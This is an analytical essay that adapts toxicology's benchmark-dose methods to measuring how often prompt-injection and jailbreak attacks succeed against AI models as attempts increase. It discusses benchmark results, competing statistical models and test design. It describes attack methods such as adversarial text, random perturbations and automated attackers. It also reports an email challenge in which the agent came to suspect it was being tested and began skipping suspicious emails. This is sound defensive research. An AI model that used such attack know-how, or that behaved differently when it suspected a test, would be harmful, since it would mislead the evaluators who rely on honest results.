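Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, are a good test of whether goals are equally hard. Gray Swan produced them with a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, measuring success within 1, 10 and 100 attempts and using attacks that had already worked on several models (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2025). Anthropic published the results as a chart in *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*. The software developer Simon Willison transcribed them, with those for four other models, in his blog post *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (2025). All five models were allowed to reason before answering.

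| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | Equal p, 10 attempts | Equal p, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | 38% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 72.4% | 53% | over 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 58% | over 99% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% | 74% | over 99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% | 74% | over 99% |

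The last two columns show what the one-hit model predicts from the success rate on the first attempt. For Opus 4.5, it predicts 1 − 0.953^10 = 38% at ten attempts and 1 − 0.953^100 = 99% at 100. The prediction at ten is only slightly too high, but the one at 100 is too high by 36 percentage points. No other value of p fits both results. A p of 1% would match the result at 100 attempts but predict only 9.6% at ten.

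The figures also show that the remaining goals became harder to achieve. The average chance of success was 4.7% on the first attempt. For goals not yet achieved, the chance per attempt averaged about 3.9% over the next nine attempts and about 0.65% over the following ninety.

Three percentages aren't enough to prove that differences between goals flattened the curve, because dependent attempts would flatten it too. An attacker who sends the same failed message a hundred times has made far fewer than a hundred independent attempts. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), which reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios broken by at least one attempt. Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had been tuned on earlier models, made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Opus 4.8 with reasoning switched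 on, 7.03% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt in every scenario had that chance of success, a given scenario would have about a one in two million chance of surviving all 200, yet 17 of the 40 survived. Against Opus 5, 0.56% of attempts succeeded. On the same assumption, about 27 of the 40 scenarios would have been broken, but only 13 were.

At low effort, it is harder to see whether some goals are harder to attack than others. On a newer benchmark in the same system card, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with fifteen. If all goals were equally hard, the rate with fifteen attempts would be about 3%. The gap is clearer for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was easier to attack. Its rate rose from 3.1% to 20.0%, but would have reached 38% if all goals were equally hard.

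The flattening in the Opus 4.5 figures may also reflect the limited number of stored attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, reports 4,700 attacks on 44 scenarios, or about 107 per scenario, so a hundred attempts nearly use them up. The model may have held out in some scenarios only because none of the stored attacks worked there, and a new attack might succeed immediately. In the competition that supplied the attacks, participants could invent new ones, and they broke all 22 models on every type of behaviour they targeted. Those models were older than Opus 4.5, so the result doesn't show that Opus 4.5 would also have failed on every type.

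### The power law and the hardest goals

The first general formula for such curves came from Hughes and colleagues, who in 2024 attacked models with many random variations of each request and found a power law:

−ln(success rate) ≈ a × N^(−b)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the model and the kind of attack. On logarithmic scales the relation is a straight line with slope −b. Once the success rate is close to 100%, its negative logarithm nearly equals the share of goals the attacker has not yet achieved, so that share also shrinks as a power of N. If b is 0.5, the attacker needs four times as many attempts to halve that share.

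This was puzzling, because the chance that all N attempts at a single request fail, (1 − p)^N, falls exponentially, and an exponential eventually falls faster than any power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reexamined the data for 159 requests and several leading models in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. They found that the chance of failure fell exponentially for each request, and that the power law appeared only when they averaged over the requests.

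The explanation for the power law depends on the hardest goals. Let p be the chance that a single attempt achieves a given goal. After N attempts, most goals with p well above 1/N have been achieved and most with p well below 1/N have not, so the share not yet achieved is roughly the share with p below 1/N. If the share of goals with p below x is proportional to x^b, the share not achieved after N attempts is proportional to N^(−b), which is the power law. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a tail of hard goals with this shape produces a power law and that, under mild conditions, nothing else can produce one if attempts are independent.

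The one exception in the data was Llama 3 8B, against which the success rate rose faster than any power law allows. Every request succeeded against this model within the permitted number of attempts, so there were no very hard requests to slow the rise in the average success rate.

Toxicologists would recognise the argument, since it derives the top of a dose-response curve from the distribution of tolerances. The argument also implies that the exponent b depends on the list of goals as much as on the model. Testers who add fifty nearly impossible requests to their list will measure a smaller b for the same model under the same attack.

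### The Beta mixture

A power law describes only the far end of the curve. Feng and colleagues' SABER method describes all of it, by assuming that the values of p follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Averaging the one-hit formula over this distribution gives the share of goals still unbroken after N attempts:

Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + N)] ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

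Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The approximation on the right holds for large N and is a power law with exponent α.

The same model has a simpler form. If a goal has survived j attempts, the chance that the next one succeeds is on average:

α / (α + β + j)

The chance falls as j grows, because a goal is probably hard if many attempts at it have failed. When Feng and colleagues attacked GPT-4.1-mini with random changes to the text, they estimated α at 0.37 and β at 2.14. These values imply a 15% chance of success on the first attempt and about 0.4% on the next attempt after a hundred failures.

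For a second attack on the same model, ADV-LLM, they estimated α at 0.16 and β at 0.44, which implies a 27% chance on the first attempt but a much fatter tail of hard goals. That is why its success curve starts higher and is then overtaken. A larger α means that the unbroken share falls faster as attempts increase. (In one passage the paper describes a small α as a sign of rapid growth, which contradicts its own formula.)

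Microbiologists have long used nearly the same formula to estimate the risk of infection from food and water. They treat each swallowed bacterium as an attempt with a small chance of starting an infection, and they let that chance vary according to a Beta distribution. If α is exactly 1, the success rate is N / (N + β), which is a Hill curve with h = 1 and a half-effect dose of β attempts. For the attack Jailbreak-R1 on GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues estimated α at 0.99 and β at 3.94, so the attack should reach half of the goals in about four attempts. The simple formula gives 84% at 20 attempts and 93% at 50, and the measured rates were 83.7% and 93.3%.

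Feng and colleagues tested the Beta assumption on twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. It passed in nine, was marginal in one and failed in two. They attribute the poor fits partly to unusually many goals with a p near 0 or near 1. A pass means only that they detected no departure from the Beta shape with 159 requests. The departures that matter most are among the hardest goals, and any list has few of those.

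### Goals that never fall

Under a Beta mixture, an attack on any goal eventually succeeds. Feng and colleagues also give a version for models that always block some requests, for instance with a filter. If a fraction π of the goals is unbreakable, the success rate levels off at 1 − π, like a Hill curve at its maximum.

In March 2026, Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran compared four types of jailbreak by the computation each used and also fitted a curve with a ceiling, a saturating exponential. This is a one-hit curve that can level off below 100%, although they applied it to a success score rather than to the share of goals achieved.

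A curve with a ceiling fits the Opus 4.5 figures well. If 37% of the goals are unbreakable and each attempt on any of the others has a 7.5% chance of success, the overall success rate would be 4.7% after one attempt, 34.1% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. The first and last match the published figures, and the middle one is about half a percentage point too high. The same kind of curve fits the other models in the chart less well. When it matches their first and last figures, it overestimates the middle one by 4 to 11 percentage points. The Opus 4.5 fit does not establish that more than a third of the scenarios are safe from any attack, especially since the attack set was static and nearly used up.

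In practice, testers can't distinguish an unbreakable scenario from a very hard one. When a scenario survives 200 attempts, as 17 did for Opus 4.8, each attempt's chance of success could still be as high as 1.5% (the upper 95% limit). At that rate, an attacker would break the scenario within 46 attempts about half the time. Testers who record it as unbreakable make the same mistake as a toxicologist who treats a no-observed-adverse-effect level as a dose with no effect.

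### Exponential growth under stronger attacks

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, writing for the Kempner Institute in June 2026, argue that a strong attack can change the law itself. They tested Llama and OLMo models with plain harmful requests and with two algorithms that add adversarial text to the request. (They call this prompt injection, but since the text is part of the user's own input it counts as a jailbreak.) For large N, they describe the share of unbroken goals as:

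C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

The middle factor is the power law, with ν as its exponent. The last factor is an exponential, which disappears if some goals have a p arbitrarily close to zero, because μ is then zero. If p is above zero even for the hardest goal, μ is positive and the exponential eventually reduces the unbroken share faster than the power law does. For example, with ν at 0.5 and a p of 1 in 1,000 for the hardest goal, the exponential becomes the faster of the two after about 500 attempts.

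In this account, a weak attack raises the chance of success on most goals but leaves some almost perfectly safe, while a strong attack raises the chance of success on every goal above a minimum. The model's strength also matters. Under attack, the curve for the small Llama-3.2-3B bent away from the power law, but the curve for a much stronger OpenAI model stayed close to it. Halder and colleagues support this account with a mathematical model of text generation borrowed from the physics of disordered magnets, in which the attack tilts a rugged landscape towards unsafe answers.

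If they are right, the most dangerous attack for a provider would be one that removes the last safe goals. Its success rate at ten attempts might look ordinary, but it would succeed on the remaining goals in far fewer attempts than a power law would predict.

### A drifting exponent

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the power law and the exponential. He treats each goal as a barrier of height E that an attempt crosses with probability p = e^(−E), and assumes that the heights are normally distributed. The values of p are then log-normally distributed. Apart from the luck in each attempt, this is the assumption behind the probit curve.

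A log-normal distribution has fewer extremely hard goals than a power law requires. The unbroken share therefore falls more and more steeply on logarithmic scales as the number of attempts, N, grows. The exponent increases by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in N.

Biroli tested this in September 2026 on five open-weight models with up to 400 harmful requests from one dataset. In most experiments he varied the attack by adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the request, which an outside attacker can't do. He confirmed the general pattern with random changes to the letters in the request. For one grid of measurements he made 100 variants of each request and drew 300 replies to each variant, and for another he made 10,000 variants with one reply each. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000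 attempts, with no sign of a plateau. The log-normal model forecast the results at large N better than the Beta mixture did.

At still higher N the curves did become exponential, as Halder and colleagues had reported, but Biroli attributes this to the length of the list. Once the attack has almost certainly succeeded on every goal but the hardest, the average curve follows the survival curve of that one goal, which is exponential. With 400 requests and his main judge, this happened for one small model at about 100 attempts. When he repeated the calculation with random subsets of the requests, the exponential began later for larger subsets. If the attack had changed the law for all goals, the starting point should not have depended on the size of the subset.

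This weakens the evidence for a change of law but doesn't rule one out. Biroli says only that the exponential is consistent with a limited list. A stronger attack is more likely to succeed on the hardest goal of any list, so the exponential would begin earlier under a strong attack in either account. His results are also limited to models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, and they exclude attacks that improve step by step, including the two algorithms Halder and colleagues used. In a human audit, only 14% of the replies the main judge had flagged were harmful, but the exponent also drifted under a stricter judge, so false positives are unlikely to explain the drift.

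Judge errors could explain some of the exponentials. A judge's false positives give every goal, even an unbreakable one, a minimum apparent p, and under Halder and colleagues' formula, a minimum p produces an exponential. Unlike the effect of a short list, this effect would remain if the testers added more goals.

### What would tell the models apart

Several models with a few adjustable parameters come close to the Opus 4.5 figures, but they imply very different results for a more persistent attacker. In the table below, the Beta, log-normal and ceiling curves match the published figures at 1 and 100 attempts, and the power law is the best-fitting straight line for all three published figures on logarithmic scales.

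| Model of the goals | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | not reported |
| Log-normal | 4.7% | 23% | 63% | 93% |
| Beta (α = 0.37, β = 7.5) | 4.7% | 28% | 63% | 84% |
| Power law (a = 2.97, b = 0.41) | 5% | 32% | 64% | 84% |
| Ceiling, 37% unbreakable | 4.7% | 34% | 63% | 63% |

A ceiling or a power law seems to fit the middle column better, but the evidence is weak. With 44 scenarios, the standard error of a success rate near 34% can be as large as 7 points, so the Beta curve's error of 6 points means little. Even the log-normal curve's error of 11 points isn't decisive, and Biroli developed that model for random variations of a request, not for attacks that people had written and selected. For all five models in the chart, a Beta curve that matches the first and last figures is 3 to 6 points too low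 in the middle. That hints at a shared flaw, but the errors may have a single cause because all five models faced the same benchmark.

The most useful addition would be the number of successes on each goal. An average success rate of 5% could mean that attacks succeed 5% of the time on every goal, or that they always succeed on one goal in twenty and never on the rest. Only the separate counts can show which. Testers already have these counts from calculating the average, and publishing them would take little effort and reveal nothing about how the attacks work.

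To study the hardest goals, testers need many attempts per goal and a long list of goals. If each attempt at a goal has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, testers need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. If one goal in a hundred is that hard, a random list of 44 goals has a 64% chance of containing none of them, compared with 2% for a list of 400.

These needs draw on the same budget of attempts. Feng and colleagues simulated how best to divide 10,000 attempts and found that about ten attempts on each of 1,000 goals gave the most precise estimate of α. That result assumes the Beta model is correct. Ten attempts can't distinguish a goal with a p of 1 in 1,000 from one with a p of 1 in 100,000, so this design would be a poor test of the model. A better test would make a few attempts on every goal and use the rest of the budget on the goals where none succeeded.

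With such data, testers could plot the exponent, meaning the percentage by which the unbroken share falls when the number of attempts rises by 1%. At large N the competing models predict different behaviour:

| Model | What happens to the exponent as attempts increase |
|---|---|
| Power law or Beta mixture | It settles at a constant |
| Log-normal mixture | It rises by a similar amount with each tenfold increase |
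| Minimum p for every goal | It eventually rises in proportion to the number of attempts |
| Some unbreakable goals | It falls towards zero |

Testers could settle the dispute over the exponential by running the same strong attack on lists of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 goals drawn from the same source. Biroli's explanation predicts that the exponential will begin after more attempts on each longer list, while Halder and colleagues' predicts that it will begin after about the same number of attempts once the lists are long enough. People would have to read the replies the judge marked as successful for the last goals achieved, because false positives would also make the exponential begin at the same point on each list.

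## Estimating a benchmark dose and its lower bound

A fitted curve gives a success rate for every level of effort, but a limit has to start from a single dose. Toxicologists first choose an amount of harm, called the benchmark response, and then use the curve to find the dose that causes it. They also have to decide how to treat harm that occurs without exposure, which of several curves to trust and how much to allow for chance. For AI models, the benchmark response needs the most care to choose, because the best-defended models fail so rarely in published tests that a conventional value can be far above the observed failure rates.

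### Extra risk

Toxicologists correct for harm that occurs without the chemical by calculating extra risk, where P(d) is the share harmed at dose d and P(0) is the share harmed with no exposure:

extra risk = (P(d) − P(0)) / (1 − P(0))

The denominator is the share of animals that would have stayed healthy without exposure. In the invented solvent experiment, 4% of the unexposed rats and 24% of those given 150 mg/kg had liver damage. The extra risk at that dose is 0.20 ÷ 0.96, or 21%. A benchmark response of 10% extra risk corresponds to damage in 13.6% of rats, so the benchmark dose is between the tested doses of 50 and 150 mg/kg.

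For a model, P(0) is the share of goals that plain requests achieve with the same number of replies as the attack. In Beyer and colleagues' test of Llama 3.1 8B, with 50 replies per goal, plain requests achieved 46% of goals and optimised prompts achieved 84%, so the extra risk was 0.38 ÷ 0.54, or 70%.

Subtracting the background makes less sense here than in toxicology, because the model itself produces the harmful answers to plain requests, whereas a solvent doesn't cause the liver damage seen in unexposed rats. If a model complies with 90% of plain harmful requests and an attack raises this to 90.5%, the extra risk is only 5%. The model would be rated resistant at that dose even though it complies with almost every harmful request. Testers who use extra risk therefore need a separate ceiling on P(0). The problem is smaller for prompt injection, since an agent will rarely forward an inbox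 to a stranger without being told to.

### How large a response to choose

The EPA's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012) recommends that assessors always report the dose for 10% extra risk so that others can compare chemicals, but it explicitly does not make 10% the default for setting limits. Ten per cent is close to the smallest increase most animal cancer studies can detect. Assessors may use 5% or lower for an overt injury, or more than 10% for an early sign that may never develop into disease. They often use 1% for studies of exposed people, because responses in these studies seldom reach 10% and assessors would have to extend the curve above the data to estimate that dose.

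A benchmark response of 10% marks a point on the curve where the data can support an estimate. Regulators then apply uncertainty factors that set the limit well below that point, so they aren't accepting harm to one person in ten. A developer would still have good reason to choose a smaller benchmark response for more severe harms, such as help with a chemical weapon, than for insults. But the test has to be able to measure the response chosen. In tests of well-defended models, as in the studies of exposed people, 10% may be higher than any response the testers saw.

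### From the curve to the lower bound

With a benchmark response in hand, toxicologists fit several curves to the same data. For the solvent, the best-fitting one-hit curve reaches 10% extra risk at about 61 mg/kg and the best-fitting log-logistic curve at about 89. (The 80 mg/kg used earlier was a round figure between the two.) Both pass close to all five groups. The EPA compares such curves with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that improves with the fit and worsens with each adjustable parameter:

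AIC = 2 × (number of parameters) − 2 × (log-likelihood)

The log-likelihood measures how probable the observed counts are under the fitted curve, and a lower AIC is better. The log-logistic curve fits the solvent data more closely but needs a third parameter, so the one-hit curve's AIC is lower by about 0.3 points, which is far too small a difference to show which curve is right.

The BMDL is the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval for the benchmark dose. In the method the EPA prefers, the assessor lowers the benchmark dose from its best estimate, refits the rest of the curve each time, and stops when the log-likelihood has fallen by 1.35. For the one-hit curve, this gives a BMDL of about 47 mg/kg. A larger experiment would normally narrow the interval and raise the BMDL, so a company that pays for more animals can expect a less restrictive limit. The agency uses the central estimate, the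 BMD, to compare chemicals. AI testers could likewise rank models by the BMD and base limits on the BMDL.

The standard calculation assumes that each dose group contains different animals. Attack tests break this assumption, because a goal achieved within 10 attempts also counts as achieved within 100. If the list happens to contain easy goals, the points on the curve rise together. *U.S. EPA Benchmark Dose Modeling Guidance* (Davis, 2017) warns that assessors who ignore a similar correlation between littermates underestimate the variation and set the BMDL too high.

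With attack data, a simple remedy is to resample whole goals. Testers with 200 goals would draw 200 at random from their own list, allowing repeats, keep all the attempts on each goal together, and refit the curve. After a few thousand repetitions, the 5th percentile of the resulting benchmark doses is an approximate BMDL. This accounts for other goals the testers could have drawn from the same source, but not for attacks that nobody tried.

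### One curve, an average, or the older method

Regulators differ on what to do when several curves fit. Under the EPA's guidance, assessors select one. They discard curves that fit badly, either overall or near the benchmark response, and compare the BMDLs of those that remain. According to Davis, assessors generally treat BMDLs within a factor of three of one another as close, and in that case they choose the curve with the lowest AIC. If the BMDLs are further apart, they choose the lowest one.

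Under that last rule, the point of departure can come from a curve that the data hardly support. In an example from Davis's slides, ten curves gave BMDLs from 42.9 to 133. The existing rule would have used the lowest as the point of departure. That value came from a one-hit curve that barely passed the test of fit and received 0.7% of the weight when the agency's statisticians weighted the curves by AIC. The statisticians were considering a new rule that would drop any curve with less than 10% of the weight. With the same data, the new rule would have selected a probit curve with a BMDL of 113, 2.6 times the lowest value.

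The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) averages across curves instead of choosing one. Its current guidance, *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022), treats every curve as an approximation to an unknown truth. For yes-or-no effects, the method fits eight curves, normally with equal starting weights, and shifts weight towards those that explain the data better. The weighted curves together give a probability distribution for the benchmark dose, and the BMDL is the value that the true benchmark dose has a 5% probability of falling below. A rougher version of this method, averaging the two solvent curves by AIC weight, gives a benchmark dose of about 74 mg/kg.

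EFSA's Bayesian method combines the data with a prior distribution, which expresses what the assessors believed beforehand. More and colleagues value this because each experiment can build on the last. They also want assessors to decide whether to use earlier results before seeing how those results change the answer. An AI developer might want to use the previous model's tests as a prior for the next model. That could save many attempts if the two models were trained alike, but if the new model's training had introduced a weakness, the prior would make the model look safer than it is.

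The EPA's reservations about averaging were mostly practical. In 2012 it considered the methods hard to apply and likely to give different results without clear guidance. Recent versions of its software can do Bayesian averaging of curves, but Britain's Committee on Toxicity notes that the agency still offers no technical guidance for this.

The British committee prefers to use benchmark doses alongside the NOAEL, whichever way assessors calculate the benchmark dose. Its members worry that users may not understand how the software produces a number, and that different packages give different answers for the same data. They also suspect that assessors who need a well-behaved curve may pass over a more informative study because its data are hard to fit. When harm appears only at the highest dose, the NOAEL may be the only usable figure. The committee wants case studies to show how far the software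 packages disagree.

Averaging across curves suits attack data better than choosing one, because several curves came close to the published figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and nobody understands jailbreaks well enough to choose the best curve in advance. But testers shouldn't use the toxicologists' list of curves unchanged. All eight of EFSA's curves for yes-or-no effects eventually reach 100%, so none allows for goals that attacks never achieve. The EPA's software has a curve with a plateau, but by default it excludes curves that rise very steeply from zero and then flatten, since these can produce implausibly low benchmark doses. Attack curves often have that shape when goals differ in difficulty. The EPA's concern also matters less here, because an attacker must make at least one attempt, so the curve below that point is irrelevant.

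The committee's practical argument for the NOAEL is also weaker for AI, because a tester can usually run more attempts the same day, while a toxicologist working from an old study can't add a dose group.

### Six thousand failed attempts

The NOAEL is most misleading when a test finds no harm at all. Suppose testers make n independent attempts and every one fails. The highest success rate still reasonably compatible with this result is the p at which (1 − p)^n equals 5%:

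p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For groups with no sick animals, the EPA uses a slightly stricter calculation, which puts the upper limit at 7% for 50 animals and 31% for ten. The EPA also cites simulations and reanalyses in which the true increase in harm at a NOAEL averaged between 5% and 20%, depending on the design.

Smaller studies therefore tend to produce higher NOAELs, and the same would happen with attacks. If 100 attempts per goal are enough to succeed on 5% of all goals, a tester who tries 20 goals has a 36% chance of seeing no successes and concluding that 100 attempts have no effect. With 200 goals the chance is about 1 in 28,000, so a developer who wanted a higher limit would have an incentive to test fewer goals.

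A public challenge in 2026 produced an unusually long run of failed attacks. The software developer Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI agent an email address and invited strangers to trick it into revealing the contents of a secret file. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a short set of written rules against obeying emails. In February, *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reported 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in three days, with no leak. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) reported 6,000 attempts by June, all unsuccessful.

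By the rule of three, the upper 95% limit on the success rate is 3 ÷ 6,000, or 0.05% per attempt. That sounds reassuring until one asks what it permits. A toxicologist working with the NOAEL would record 6,000 attempts as the highest dose without an effect. The benchmark method has no finite central estimate, because the estimated success rate is zero, but it does have a lower bound. Under the one-hit model:

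BMDL = n × ln(1 − benchmark response) / ln(0.05)

For 6,000 failures, this gives lower bounds of about 20 attempts for a 1% chance of success and about 210 for a 10% chance. In general, the lower bound is roughly the number of failed attempts divided by 300 for a 1% chance, or by 28 for a 10% chance. Testers would need about 30,000 failures in a row to be 95% confident that an attacker with 100 attempts has less than a 1% chance of success.

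Even these figures assume that the 6,000 attempts were independent and that the agent considered each one. Irarrázaval's account gives reasons to doubt both assumptions. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes, which hardly count as independent attempts. Counting the 2,000 or so participants instead of their emails would triple the limit to 0.15% per participant. After a few hundred attacks, the agent also began to skip emails that looked like prompt injection, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that it was probably the subject of a coordinated security exercise. An assistant handling someone's ordinary email would have less reason to suspect an attack.

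The agent was also guarding only one secret, and all 6,000 attempts pursued the same goal. In dose-response terms, the test was like a study of one animal that survived a very large dose. It provides some evidence about this file and these instructions, but almost none about what share of other goals attackers would achieve.

The largest limitation is that the rule of three covers only attempts drawn from the same source as the ones that failed. Most of the February emails were one-shot tries, and Irarrázaval thought a patient attacker who exchanged 20 messages with the agent would be more dangerous. Willison took the result as a sign that developers' training against such attacks is working, but still advised against using an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage. Gray Swan's automated attacker later succeeded in 7% of its attempts against Claude Opus 4.8, a newer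 model, on coding tasks, about 140 times the upper limit from the email challenge. The tasks differ, so the ratio can't be used to compare the two models, but it does show that a bound from one kind of attack is a poor guide to the success rate of another.

### A benchmark dose for Claude Opus 5

Tests with a few successes allow a proper estimate, and the system card for Claude Opus 5 has the figures for one. On its newer prompt injection benchmark, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 stored attacks, which its makers chose because they worked on several models. Anthropic ran them without the extra safeguards that its products add. The background rate is presumably close to zero, so the extra risk nearly equals the success rate.

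The one-hit model requires only the first figure, a 0.2% chance of success on every attempt. Its predicted success rate reaches 1% after ln(0.99) ÷ ln(0.998), or about 5 attempts, and 10% after about 53, but it already overestimates the success rate at 15 attempts. The Beta model can match both figures exactly, with α at about 0.025 and β at about 12.3. Its predicted success rate reaches 1% after about 6 attempts and 10% after about 840.

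The two models give benchmark doses within one attempt of each other for a 1% response, but their doses for a 10% response differ by a factor of 16. A 1% response lies between the two published rates, so any smooth curve that passes near both will reach 1% at about the same number of attempts. A 10% response is five times the highest rate in the data. Beyond 15 attempts, the Beta estimate depends on how many very hard scenarios the model assumes, which no measurement constrains.

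Rounding makes the second estimate worse, because a published 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%. The table shows the Beta calculation repeated at both ends of that range, with the second figure held at exactly 2.0%.

| Curve | Success rate at 1 attempt | Attempts for a 1% response | Attempts for a 10% response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hit | 0.20% | 5 | 53 |
| Beta | 0.15% | 7 | 135 |
| Beta | 0.20% | 6 | 840 |
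| Beta | 0.25% | 5 | 4,400 |

The 10% dose changes by a factor of more than 30 depending on the next digit of the first-attempt success rate, which Anthropic had no reason to report. A higher first-attempt rate leads to a higher benchmark dose because, if more of the 2.0% comes from the first attempt, the next 14 must have added less. Under the Beta model, this implies that the remaining scenarios are very hard. If the 2.0% is also rounded, the possible range widens to between about 110 and 6,400 attempts.

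Averaging the curves wouldn't help much, because the weights depend on how well each curve fits at 1 and 15 attempts. Curves that agree there would get similar weights however far apart they are at 500. EFSA's procedure would at least expose the problem, because assessors also report the upper end of the interval, and a very large ratio between the two ends is a sign that the data can't support the estimate.

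The 1% dose is much steadier but still imprecise. The table gives only central estimates, and Anthropic published no counts or intervals from which to calculate a BMDL. If each of the 1,130 attacks had run once, 0.2% would mean two successes. The upper 95% limit on the rate would then be 0.56%, and the one-hit BMDL for a 1% response would be about two attempts, compared with the central estimate of five. Even this is probably too optimistic, because it treats 1,130 attacks on 28 scenarios as 1,130 independent trials. A 2.0% success rate across 28 scenarios amounts to little more than half a scenario. If all the successes came from one scenario, 36% of resampled scenario lists would omit it and show no successes.

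Successes bunched in this way in another test from the same system card. Gray Swan's automated attacker targeted Opus 5 in 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer through its screen. With reasoning switched on and no extra safeguards, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, all in one scenario. If each scenario received 200 attempts, as in the coding test, that scenario had 15 successes. A one-hit curve fitted to the average would put the 10% dose at about 20 attempts, but even at 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker succeeded in only one of the 14, or 7%.

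The averaged curve and a curve that assumes one vulnerable scenario and 13 safe ones both reach a 1% response after about two attempts. For a 10% response, the averaged curve gives 20 attempts, while the other gives no dose because it can't exceed one in 14, or about 7%. That doesn't establish that a larger collection would stay below 10%. With one of 14 scenarios broken, the share of a larger collection that would be broken within 200 attempts could be as high as 30%.

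### Designing a test that can support the estimate

The most direct improvement is to choose the benchmark response before the test and collect data with response rates both below and above it. For Opus 5, that would mean either using a benchmark response of 1% or continuing until the attacks had broken at least three of the 28 scenarios. If more attempts with stored attacks only repeat old failures, testers need new attacks or a stronger attacker. They shouldn't choose 1% merely because the results turned out low, since the choice also determines the limit. Fixing the response in advance, with a stated reason, gives a developer less room to choose one that produces a convenient dose.

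Testers also need more dose levels than the curve has parameters. The Beta model has two parameters and the Opus 5 text gives two figures, so the curve was bound to fit, and the fit is not evidence for the model. A third figure, for 10 attempts, appears only in a chart. The EPA sets a minimum of one dose group per parameter and describes simulations of where best to place the groups. The narrowest intervals came from studies with two groups above the background rate, one of them near the benchmark response. Doubling the number of litters in each group from 10 to 20 made almost no difference for those designs. The Committee on Toxicity likewise asks for studies with more dose levels rather than many animals in a few groups.

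Half of that advice applies to attack tests. Testers can add dose levels without running more attempts, because recording which attempt first succeeded in each scenario gives them the success rate at every number of attempts up to the maximum. But all the dose levels share the same scenarios, so 200 of them on 28 scenarios still provide only 28 independent cases. Attack tests therefore need many scenarios, even though the simulated litter studies didn't need more litters. If no attack succeeds, testers need about 300 scenarios to conclude with 95% confidence that attacks would succeed in at most 1% of scenarios within the same number of attempts.

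Publishing the counts for each goal would help to tell the competing curves apart and would also remove the rounding problem. The EPA fits yes-or-no data using the exact numbers of animals affected and tested, never a rounded percentage. For Opus 5's benchmark, a 28-line table of the attempts, successes and first success in each scenario could replace the range of 110 to 6,400 attempts with an interval that reflects the evidence.

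## Extrapolating from test volumes to deployment volumes

Toxicologists test at high doses and extrapolate down to the lower doses people receive, whereas AI testers have to extrapolate up. Testers make between one and a few thousand attempts at each goal before release, and afterwards attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available. A provider can cap each account at a number of attempts that testers have covered, but a thousand accounts making 100 attempts each would make 100,000 in total, which is more than the testers tried.

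### What changes when the dose goes up

Toxicologists who extrapolate from high doses to low ones have measurements on both sides of the doses that matter, because they also measure how often harm occurs in a control group that receives no dose. They may still disagree about the shape of the curve in between. Testers who extrapolate to deployment volumes have measurements only at lower volumes, and they can't check the upper end before release without making as many attempts as the attackers will.

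Test results alone put very wide limits on the success rate at higher volumes. In the published figures for Claude Opus 4.5, attacks reached 63% of goals within 100 attempts. Extra attempts can't undo a success, so the rate at 1,000 attempts must be at least 63%. If attempts are independent, it can be at most 1 − 0.37^10, or 99.995%, which it reaches only if all goals are equally hard. Any forecast between those limits depends on an assumption about how the goals differ in difficulty.

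A forecast for deployment depends mostly on rare cases, and how the volume grows determines which ones. If attackers keep repeating attempts on the same goals, the forecast depends on the hardest goals, because attackers will already have achieved the easier ones. If more people send different queries, it depends on the most dangerous queries, which may be too rare to appear in a test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example in which one prompt in a hundred million is likely to make a chat model comply with a request it should refuse. Testers who tried a million prompts would probably not find one, but users who sent ten billion would send about a hundred.

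Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, looked for rare failures by sending each of 313 plain harmful requests 10,000 times to each of five small open-weight models. Llama 3.1 8B's single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply in 10,000. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The true increases may be much smaller, because an automatic judge's false positives also accumulate over 10,000 replies.

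Testers can replace some of the extrapolation with measurement. Angell and colleagues sampled from an altered version of each model that gives harmful answers more often, then weighted each reply by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. It also doesn't yet cover the range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion that *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes as out of reach for plain sampling.

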